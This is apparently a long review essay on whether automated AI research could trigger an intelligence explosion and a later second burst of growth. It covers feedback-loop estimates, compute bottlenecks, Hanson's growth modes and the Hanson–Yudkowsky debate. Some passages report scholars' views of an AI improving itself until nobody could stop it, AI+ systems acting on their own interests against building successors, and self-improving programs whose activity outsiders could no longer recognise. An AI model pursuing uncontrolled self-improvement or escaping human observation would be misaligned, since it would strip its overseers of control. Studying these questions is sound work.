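Converting the ratio into the growth exponent requires a value for λ. If λ is 0.6, a ratio of 1.4 gives a β of about 0.43 and an exponent, 1 + λ − β, of about 1.17. The table shows the other estimates converted in the same way.

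| Field | Estimated ratio λ/β | Growth exponent r if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.17 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | 1.23 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | 1.45 |

The threshold for both numbers is 1, and only chess falls below it. But the chess programs, logic solvers and linear programming methods in these studies did not use deep learning, and the reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data instead of computing power. Image recognition is the closest match to current AI, and its range includes values above and below 1. Even that figure measures the computing power needed to train a program, while the number of AI researchers that can run on a given set of chips depends on the computing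 power each one uses. Eth and Davidson argue that the computing power needed for training and for running falls at similar rates, as OpenAI found for image recognition, where training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

They then adjust the estimate for three things the data leave out. Developers improve models after the main training, for instance by giving them better tools, and these gains multiply the gains from better training, which might double the ratio. Progress that lets AI do new things, instead of doing the same things more efficiently, might double it again. These two additions bring their best guess to between about 1 and 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly, whereas a software-only explosion would run on a fixed stock of chips.

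Eth and Davidson put the probability of such an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all AI research, hardware stays constant and people do not intervene. They gave the number in a footnote so that readers would not anchor on it. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill are slightly more confident and consider it more likely than not that the software loop would accelerate.

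With λ at 0.6, the range of 0.5 to 2 gives a growth exponent between 0.4 and 1.3. At the low end, progress slows, with each doubling taking about 52% longer than the last. At the high end it accelerates, with each doubling taking 19% less time. The adjustments are also judgments, and each changes the ratio by a factor of about two, which is large given that the measured figure for image recognition is only 0.4 above the threshold.

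### How much a small difference matters

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio λ/β is 1.2 and the growth exponent is 1.1. Each doubling of software efficiency then multiplies its growth rate by 2^(0.6−0.5), or about 1.07. The doubling times form a shrinking geometric series that sums to about 15 times the duration of the first doubling (the exact factor is 1/(1 − 2^(−0.1))). At that point, software efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

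If λ is 0.4 instead, the ratio is 0.8 and the growth exponent is 0.9. The growth rate falls by about 7% with each doubling, so each one takes longer than the last. The table shows both cases, assuming the first doubling takes one month.

| Improvement in software efficiency | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 4.4 months | 5.8 months |
| 1,000 times | 7.5 months | 14 months |
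| 1 million times | 11 months | 3.5 years |
| 1 billion times | 13 months | 8 years |
| Infinite | 15 months | never |

After a 32-fold improvement, the two cases are only about six weeks apart. A company in the middle of this process would have trouble using its own growth figures to tell which case it was in, especially if its measurements were noisy.

Trammell doubts that λ would stay constant as the number of researchers exploded. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 would turn the first case into the second.

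How long the first doubling would take is a separate question. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months. Their figure is a compromise between the efficiency of training language models, which doubles every eight months, and the price of running them, which halves every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Cunningham and colleagues give a slower figure of one doubling every nine months, based on better algorithms cutting the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

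Eth and Davidson calculate that the chips used to train a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expect this number to reach many millions within a few years. They guess that the extra labour from full automation would shorten the doubling time to a month or two. Some copies might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, which would reduce the initial gain.

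Progress could therefore be fast even if it gradually slows. In one of their examples, the ratio is 0.7, researchers don't duplicate each other's work, and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the current annual improvement in leading AI systems, which also comes from more and better chips.

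Training time could slow an explosion down. Eth and Davidson consider a first training run of two months, with each later run taking 90% as long as the one before. Any number of runs would then fit into 20 months. If each run took 75% as long as the last, they would fit into eight. But shortening the runs uses up part of any gain in training efficiency. A 30-fold gain could make runs three times shorter and leave a factor of ten for building better models. Davidson estimated that retraining would make getting from full automation to superhuman AI take between one and three times as long. These calculations let training times shrink towards zero, which is a condition for singular growth in Ord's analysis.

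### Feedback between fields

Better AI can improve chip design, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Davidson and colleagues model such links as a network in which research and automation in one field make research in others more productive. In their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other fields produced a singularity within six years.

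A much simpler calculation than Eth and Davidson's shows how automating 5% of the work could matter. Suppose the ratio λ/β for software is 0.8, so feedback from software research alone would die out. For AI chips, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of about 5, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research spending doubled computing power per dollar five times. If AI labour has a 5% weight in chip research, the chip loop adds 0.05 × 5, or 0.25. The total is 1.05, just above the threshold of 1, which neither loop would reach alone. The figure of 5 may be too high, because chips also became cheaper through mass production and factory experience.

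Davidson and colleagues also find that growth can still be explosive when AI cannot do some tasks, as long as it becomes able to do them quickly enough. The six-year figure starts from the complete automation of software research, not from 2026.

### Bottlenecks in computing power and human labour

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips. A million AI researchers could generate ideas far faster than a fixed set of data centres could test them. If chips limit research in this way, growth in computing power may explain much of the past progress that Eth and Davidson attribute to researchers.

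If labour and computing power contributed equally to research, adding labour alone would have only half the effect that the simple model assumes. The ratio for image recognition would fall from 1.4 to 0.7, or lower if computing power grew faster than the number of researchers, as it probably did.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They call inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If a company multiplies its AI labour by 100 while its computing power stays the same, and the two inputs start with equal weight, research output rises about 30-fold with an elasticity of 2 and 10-fold with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, output does not quite double, and even unlimited labour could not more than double it.

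In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate which of these descriptions fits AI research, and got opposite answers from two models. They estimated that labour and computing power are substitutes in their baseline model, but complements in a second model that accounts for the size of the most advanced AI systems. The second model would be right if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading AI systems. A company with ten times as many chips and AI systems ten times as large could then run no more useful experiments than before. Both of the paper's models are plausible, so its estimates don't settle the dispute.

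Eth and Davidson offer several replies to the objection. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more experiments. Researchers can often learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also use experiments better by catching bugs before a run, stopping it as soon as the result is clear, and comparing the result with everything already known. They could favour work that needs little computing power, such as improving the tools around a model.

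The first two replies are weaker if important effects appear only at the largest scale. Eth and Davidson also note that as computing power grew, researchers could keep making the easy improvements that each new scale allowed. On fixed hardware those would run out, so further improvements might become harder to find more quickly than they have in the past.

Human labour is a bottleneck for as long as AI can do only some of the tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that most estimates combine. Efficiency adds more automated workers, while capability raises α, the share of research tasks that they can do. Even with unlimited computing power, the research capacity of L human workers and their AI systems cannot exceed:

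L / (1−α)^(1/(1−s))

Here s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1. If s is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks, research capacity can be at most four times what humans could achieve alone. The limit is 100 times if AI can do 90% of tasks, and 10,000 times if it can do 99%. If tasks cannot substitute for each other at all, these limits fall to 2, 10 and 100 times.

Efficiency gains without new capability would therefore stop helping once people became the limiting factor. New capability without efficiency gains also fails to sustain acceleration, because progress would slow as new ideas became harder to find. Efficiency gains counter this by expanding the automated workforce, much as population growth expands the human one. An estimate of today's loop has to include the human limit, which Eth and Davidson avoid by assuming full automation, where α is 1.

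### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how much the productivity of AI research currently rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one scale. The feedback loop would sustain an acceleration if each point added at least 15%. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimated that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived. Compounded over ten points, 9% would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at 15%.

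On this estimate, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs for a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out such an acceleration in the near future. They also warn that AI might become much better at AI research, or at tests of it, without improving as quickly at other economically valuable work, so an acceleration on the index would not guarantee an equal one in the wider economy.

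The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a September 2026 guest post on the economics writer Noah Smith's blog, he argued that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. That would put it at roughly 10% to 20% of the necessary strength, compared with the 60% implied by Cunningham and colleagues. Naam expects AI to improve itself with growing autonomy, but thinks diminishing returns will prevent a runaway loop, barring a major conceptual breakthrough.

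Much of Naam's evidence concerns how little research AI does without help. OpenAI's internal figures show that its models completed, unaided, 86% of research tasks that would take a human less than 15 minutes. If success on each task were independent, a model would complete a chain of ten such tasks only about 22% of the time. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a human about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from GPT-5.6 Sol's general capability score, Naam estimates that it reaches the same success rate on METR coding tasks of about four hours. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but considers the 16-fold gap too large for that to explain fully. Anthropic's figures show that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of its research tasks, but completed none autonomously.

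These numbers show that AI has not fully automated research. They are weaker evidence of how strong the loop is, because a model that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save its user a lot of time. Naam's other arguments are more relevant to the loop's strength. He says that further acceleration would require exponentially more money and computing power, and that the overall rate of AI progress showed no sign of increasing.

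Evidence against the last of these points soon appeared. Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) contrasts Naam's case with a November report by METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR found that progress had accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check these findings, because METR relied on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own index of AI ability. Even if correct, the findings would not prove that the loop can sustain itself, because feedback below the threshold also speeds up progress.

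Smith also presents the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI quickly went from poor to superhuman. In both fields, AI systems can check many answers and practise thousands of times. Patel estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop. Fifty times as much labour would make research about ten times as fast if λ is 0.6, and about five times as fast if λ is 0.4. But a single increase in labour does not change λ/β, so it does not determine whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

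The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas lean towards Naam's side. According to Smith, they find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, and they infer from their model that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out, because β is above zero whenever ideas get harder to find, and an explosion only requires β to be smaller than λ.

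### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from estimating the loop at different stages. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after AI had taken over all the research, while Naam, like Cunningham and colleagues, asks how strong the feedback is when people still do much of the work. The same underlying returns could produce all three results. If λ/β is 1.2 and AI labour has a weight of 15% in research, the loop's strength is 0.15 × 1.2, or 0.18. To reach the threshold of 1, it would need to be 5.6 times stronger, a multiple within Naam's range. With a weight of 50%, the strength would be 0.6, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate. At full automation, it would be 1.2, which is enough for runaway growth.

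A weak feedback loop today therefore suggests that no intelligence explosion has started, but it is poor evidence against one after full automation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) predicts that AI will automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. If the remaining tasks are hard to automate, however, dependence on human work could keep the loop below the threshold for an explosion for much longer.

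The estimates also use different measures of research effort and progress. Epoch counted authors, Cunningham and colleagues used productivity gains and a capability index, and Garicano and Imas looked at spending. Total spending includes the computing power researchers use, which a count of authors leaves out. Software efficiency can improve without AI becoming able to do any new research tasks.

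Some of the missing data already exist inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. These figures would improve estimates of the current feedback loop, but AI labour and computing power have grown together, so their effects are hard to separate in historical data.

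*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for testing the returns to research directly. The most useful measurement would be how much faster algorithms improve when a company adds AI labour without adding chips for experiments. A company could give comparable teams the same computing budget for experiments but different amounts of AI labour, then compare how far each team reduced the cost of training a model to a fixed standard. Repeating the test with larger AI workforces and better models would show whether λ falls as the workforce grows and whether the share of work that still needs people is shrinking.

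## Whether rapid growth would resume after superintelligence

Any intelligence explosion would eventually slow down, because each cycle of self-improvement probably takes some minimum time and ability probably has a maximum level. A second singularity would require rapid growth to start again after that. Nobody has seen such a restart, so arguments about whether it would happen rely on ideas about what intelligence can do, estimates of how far computing is from its physical limits, and the history of the world economy.

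### From AI to AI+ to AI++

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) breaks Good's argument into explicit steps. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that people will build AI, AI will soon lead to AI+, and AI+ will soon lead to AI++, unless something stops these systems from using their abilities.

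Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron might produce human-level AI, but a more exact copy would be no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is more promising because developers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that gains in intelligence always bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows 100-fold within 49 generations. If the gains keep halving instead, intelligence soon levels off before reaching AI++.

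Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he expects a 10% gain in intelligence to bring breakthroughs that make the next generation's gain much larger than 10%. As evidence, he says that Alan Turing's design ability was only a relatively small step above an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

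The philosopher David Thorstad replies that this evidence is "local rather than global". Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so this one period can't show that proportional gains would continue through dozens of generations. Thorstad also suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability may not rise together.

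Chalmers's argument needs proportional gains only from AI+ to AI++. It would also work for a narrower ability, such as programming, if better programmers can build proportionally better programmers. But this makes the argument less useful for predicting a second acceleration. If proportional gains stop at AI++, the argument gives no reason to expect them to restart, and if they never stop, growth continues without a pause and there is only one explosion.

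If every generation takes the same time, proportional gains produce only exponential growth. Chalmers gets faster growth by adding Solomonoff's idea that each machine also works faster than the last, though he expects physical limits to prevent anything from becoming infinite.

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation. An AI+ system might decide that building a successor was against its own interests. If the first AI+ system was strongly motivated to build better ones, progress would probably continue, but if such a system came later, other AI+ systems might stop it. Growth after superintelligence could therefore depend on how many powerful systems exist and what their goals are.

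### Three loops that run out at different times

A pause followed by a new burst of growth is more plausible if AI progress has several sources. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves software, including algorithms, data and training methods. In the second, AI designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots produce more chips, which includes mining the materials and building the factories.

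The essay predicts that the loops will start in that order. AI companies can most easily automate their own work, which happens entirely on computers. Chip design also happens largely on computers, but much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice inside other companies. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly. The table gives the essay's rough estimates for each loop on its own.

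| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² to 10¹³ times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵ times on Earth, and another 10⁹ times with all the sun's energy |

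The software figure is the least certain. It assumes that training the first AI at the level of top human experts takes 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, while a human brain learns with about 10²⁴, so matching the brain would make training 100,000 times as efficient. It also includes a guess that software could become 10 million times as efficient as the brain, for a total gain of 10¹² (the paper's summary gives 10¹³). Chips might improve 100-fold with current technology, and a million-fold if they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing needs to erase a bit of information.

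Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, software would reach its limit in 12 years, and all three loops would reach theirs in 32, even if they could use all the sun's energy. The authors find it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day, which would shorten the 32 years to 15 weeks.

These loops could produce two separate bursts. In the "bumpy" scenario, software quickly becomes about 1,000 times as efficient, then improves more slowly. The chip loops take over later, starting somewhat slowly but eventually becoming extremely fast.

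Suppose that software doubles in efficiency every month for ten months and then stops improving, and that AI labour in chip research rises by the same factor of about 1,000. With a λ of 0.6, chip research would become about 63 times as fast, so AI could do a decade's worth in two months. But if the new designs required new factories that took two years to build, effective compute would grow slowly until the factories opened and the new chips started a second burst of growth.

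The pause may not happen. In the paper's "rapid" scenario, software improves a million-fold or more, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in the chip loops so much that these loops take over driving progress before software improvement noticeably slows. In its "gradual" scenario, progress accelerates only once all three loops are running, so there is no separate first burst.

Even the bumpy scenario may not count as a second singularity. In this scenario, significantly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion, so the second burst would produce superintelligence rather than follow it. The scenario does show how growth can stop and restart, but the first burst would have to go further, or start from more capable AI, for the second to count as a second singularity.

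The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours also expects the software loop to run out fairly quickly and the industrial loops to continue. Its article *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives an economic reason for the pause, which is that another AI chip may earn less than it costs to make once everyone has the equivalent of 100 experts checking every small decision. Robots would change this by letting AI build things as well as advise on them.

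A renewed expansion might be much slower than the first. 80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI economic model in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each make the economy grow by 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At that rate, the economy would still take more than two and a half years to double. Growth would accelerate further if the robots and AI systems also improved technology.

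More companies would probably control the later feedback loops, such as the one in chip technology, than the first one, in software. A software explosion could leave a single company far ahead, whereas chip technology depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States.

### Hanson's growth modes

The closest forerunner of the second singularity is Robin Hanson's theory that the world economy grows in a series of modes. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted a model to 54 estimates of world production over the last two million years. Each mode is a period of steady exponential growth that lasts until a much faster mode replaces it.

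| Mode | Time the economy takes to double | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |
| Possible next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Unknown |

Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson also included an earlier growth mode, in which animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. Hunting grew about 150 times as fast as that. Speeding up industry by any one of these three factors gives the next mode a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's December 2000 revision describes the new doubling time as "measured in days, not years".

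Hanson also explains why growth might stay steady for a long time and then speed up. At any time, some activities are growing faster than the economy around them, but they usually slow down when the economy's size limits them. Very rarely, one of them changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match. This may be possible only once the economy has reached a certain size, density or level of technology, so each growth mode would create the conditions for the next.

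*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) imagines the next growth mode as an economy of "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Employers could copy a good worker as often as they liked, and factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce machines. Hanson estimates that this economy would double in less than a month and that the era would last only a year or two. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said that after that era "something else may happen, I know not what".

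A typical em would think 1,000 times as fast as a human, so an em era of a year or two would feel to it like one or two thousand years. In a talk about the book, Hanson noted that past transitions between eras took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. If that pattern continued, the transition from the em era to the next would take less than a month.

Hanson's blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish* suggests human-level AI software as one possible successor. If ems (emulated human brains) arrived when ordinary AI software was halfway to human level, the other half would take about ten doublings of the economy, or ten months at one doubling a month, so human-level AI software would appear within the em era. Instead, AI software has advanced quickly and nobody has emulated a human brain. The growth argument doesn't depend on ems, however, because other kinds of machine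 labour could also be cheap to copy.

As in a second singularity, growth in this theory accelerates again after machines have taken over most work, and stronger competition is one of the reasons Hanson gives for the em economy growing faster than ours. But the theory is about the size of the economy, which can grow enormously without any individual mind becoming more intelligent. Hanson also thinks AI is unlikely to improve explosively in one place and take over the world.

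The forecast depends heavily on the model. A simpler model in the same paper, which adds four exponential curves, gives possible doubling times for the next mode ranging from under three weeks to four years. When Hanson fitted both models only to data up to 1900, the simpler one predicted 35-fold economic growth in the twentieth century and his preferred one predicted 22-fold, while the economy grew 37-fold. The preferred model also implies that the industrial economy should by now be moving towards a doubling time of about six years. Hanson put the actual doubling time at about 15 years, and 80,000 Hours describes growth as steady over the last century.

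Other researchers doubt that the historical record can support such forecasts. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a contributor who has modelled the same history writes that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may reveal no more than informal debate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the long history of acceleration or to the recent slowdown.

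The pattern also can't continue for long. If a monthly doubling time fell by another factor of 150, the economy would double every five hours. Hanson expected growth in the next mode to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most, and did not know how many faster modes could come before that.

### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and ceilings

Thorstad thinks predictions of growth over many orders of magnitude need very strong evidence, because fast growth often stops. In a famous 1960 model that extrapolated accelerating population growth, world population became infinite in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and by 2019 the United Nations expected the total to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

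Growth could slow partly because ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Thorstad adds that the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on it.

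80,000 Hours draws the opposite lesson from the same history. Investment in chips rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold, which fits the estimate of about five doublings of computing power for each doubling of research spending. Ideas did get harder to find, but not quickly enough to stop the chip loop. However, chips were still far from their physical limits during those decades, which weakens this argument. Forethought expects returns to fall as the limits get closer, and a second acceleration might have to start near them.

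Bottlenecks are also a problem, because the steps AI can't speed up limit the whole process. Thorstad doubts that mining, factory construction and power generation could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Supporters of the chip loops can accept this, since they expect long delays at first, but it means the pause between two bursts of growth could last for years.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips increased from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. Exponential growth in computing has brought only linear improvement in weather forecasts and protein-folding predictions. As with chess ratings, this difference depends partly on the choice of scale.

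Forethought's estimates of AI ability already allow for much of this effect. If past trends hold, the full improvement in software would equal only about four advances the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better chips would add about two more, and producing more chips would add between two and five. A second burst could therefore increase effective compute enormously and still bring only a few such advances.

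Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, puts the problem of harder ideas into an equation that he takes from Nick Bostrom:

dI/dt = O/R

A system's "recalcitrance" is how strongly it resists improvement. If recalcitrance stays constant while the effort that goes into improving the system rises in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows linearly, without an explosion.

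Benthall does not consider this decisive, because R might rise more slowly. To find out how R behaves, he examines prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or using better data. Its calculations can't become more than perfectly accurate or run faster than the hardware allows. He also argues that a system has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions without data.

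This is a good argument against a program becoming superintelligent just by rewriting its own code. It is weaker against a system that can design chips, build laboratories and collect data, and Benthall agrees that how hard these are to get depends on the system's surroundings. His analysis therefore suggests that once a system had improved its algorithms as far as it could, a second acceleration would require more hardware or more information.

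The possible ceilings that Toby Ord describes in an essay for Forethought also differ in how hard they would be to raise. If neural networks are far worse than the best possible algorithm, a new design could raise the ceiling on existing chips, perhaps within months. If silicon is the limit, AI would need a new kind of chip and factories to make it. If energy is the limit, AI would need new power stations or, on the largest scale, equipment in space to collect sunlight. Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. The remaining ceiling is a lack of data, and more intelligence may not be enough to overcome it.

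### Skills that need practice in the real world

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would not become superintelligent at most things, because they could not practise them. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A closed-off AI system could keep raising its test scores while hardly improving at tasks in the outside world.

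Reed thinks AI systems become good at whatever they get to practise. The internet contains a huge amount of code, so a model trained on it learns from examples of the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. A model can read every strategy guide to a board game and still play badly, and predicting the text of a president's biography doesn't teach it how to win an election.

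Future AI might learn from far fewer examples, but Reed replies that this doesn't help when there are none. AI could also practise in simulations, but the designers of a simulation must already know what success looks like, and even coding tests can be misleading. On SWE-Bench, a popular coding test, human maintainers of the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can simulate exactly what customers will think of a new product, because they haven't yet decided.

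The best answer is that AI systems might leave the data centre without knowing how to run a company but learn to do so very quickly, through continual learning. Reed doubts that they could develop such a good learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Mathematics, programming and games already offer many different problems whose solutions computers can check, but nobody knows how well a learning method developed on those would work in business or war. Copies of an AI system could also practise in thousands of places at once and share what they learned, although this wouldn't speed up tasks that take years to show results.

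Reed thinks superintelligence is possible but will require widespread use of AI in the economy. If he is right, progress could slow once AI systems have learned what they can inside data centres, then speed up when companies put them to work and collect the results. As in Forethought's bumpy scenario, this second burst would lead to general superintelligence rather than follow it.

### Whether anyone would notice

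A second acceleration could happen without people recognising it. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) considers what the members of a society of intelligent programs ("insiders") and the humans watching them ("outsiders") would experience as the society's computers became faster.

If the programs and their virtual surroundings sped up equally, insiders would notice no change in their own world, because their minds would speed up along with their clocks. They could detect the change only by looking outside, where everything would seem to slow down. If the extra computing power went into creating more programs instead, each individual would remain as intelligent as before. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, but Hutter doesn't think this necessarily follows from its size.

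Outsiders would notice the acceleration at first. They could record what the programs did and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind, and eventually their recording equipment would be too slow to keep up. The programs would also have reasons to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter suspects that humans would see a strange physical process and no longer connect it with intelligence.

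Outsiders could still measure some effects of a second acceleration. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. Outsiders might miss an inward acceleration, but an outward one would compete with them for resources. Even if they couldn't follow the programs' thinking, they could count factories, measure energy use and see whether these were doubling faster than before.

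Hutter also questions whether intelligence can rise indefinitely. He uses a scale from zero to one that measures how well a system achieves its goals across all possible environments. AIXI, a theoretical system that no real computer can run, has the highest score. Humans might already be close enough to this maximum to understand even far more powerful machines, though Hutter doubts it. Near the top of the scale, a tiny advantage might still decide which of two rival systems wins, so competition could remain intense after intelligence had almost stopped rising.

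### A shorter loop or a higher ceiling

In Ord's phases of an intelligence explosion, the speed of growth depends on how long each self-improvement loop takes and how far ability is below its ceiling. This suggests, although Ord does not draw the conclusion himself, that if each loop multiplies ability by about the same factor, growth can speed up again only if the loop becomes shorter or the ceiling rises.

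Raising the ceiling on AI ability would let growth resume, but not necessarily at its earlier pace. Suppose that ability has been doubling every month and has almost reached its ceiling. If better chips raised the ceiling a million-fold, there would be room for about 20 more doublings. These would take about 20 months at the old pace, but about 20 years if each one required a new generation of chips that took a year to produce.

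If ability is still far below its ceiling, raising the ceiling only makes the steady phase last longer, while shortening the loop would speed up growth immediately. Cutting the doubling time from a month to half a month would raise annual growth from about 4,000-fold to about 17 million-fold.

A second burst faster than the first would therefore need a shorter feedback loop, and probably a higher limit on growth too if the first burst had come close to the old one. The loops that remain after software improvements run out are currently slow because they involve factories, mines and power stations. Forethought's best evidence that they could become much faster comes from biology. Fruit flies can double in number within days, and each new fly has a small working brain, but nobody knows whether machines could make general-purpose chips that quickly.

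Neither a shorter loop nor a higher ceiling requires more than one AI system, so rivalry would matter only if it brought about one of them sooner.

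## When several independent AI systems would speed one another up

Copies of an AI system that work for the same owner can share everything they learn. Independent AI systems can trade discoveries too, but they may also hide them, compete for the same chips or attack each other. Rivalry could therefore make progress after superintelligence faster or slower than it would be under a single owner with the same total resources.

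### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about whether one AI system would pull far ahead of the others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), in which "foom" means a very fast rise in ability. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve itself, mostly without outside help, until nobody could stop it. Hanson expected many developers to trade improvements and advance together.

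Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help improve each other. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better ones. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

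Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a competitor's output improves its own resources or design. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

The debate depended on what makes AI better. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its few most important design features, from its content, the many small pieces it accumulates. If content matters most, developers with common standards can use each other's work, so one project is unlikely to get far ahead. But a few brilliant ideas could put one project too far ahead for the others to catch up if architecture matters most. Hanson calculated that 20 insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it a million times more effective, but he considered even this nowhere near enough to take over the world. He also saw little evidence that such insights come in quick succession.

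Yudkowsky thought AI systems would be bad at trading improvements. He argued that even two systems running the same program would in effect think in different languages if each saw an apple for the first time and formed its own concept of it. Trading would be harder still between systems with different designs, so improvements would stay in the systems that made them. Hanson replied that AI designs were incompatible because academics had little reason to make them compatible, whereas commercial software developers try much harder to match standards and share code.

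Later developments in AI gave each of them some support. Leading systems now use similar kinds of neural network and can exchange text and code, so many discoveries are easy to pass on. But developers can't simply copy what one network has learned into another with a different internal structure.

Yudkowsky allowed an exception to his general rule that matters more for a second singularity than the rule itself. He thought translation problems were less likely to stop superintelligences in the long run, and that sufficiently sophisticated minds could trade some abstract insights. Rival AIs might therefore share little during the first explosion and much more after it.

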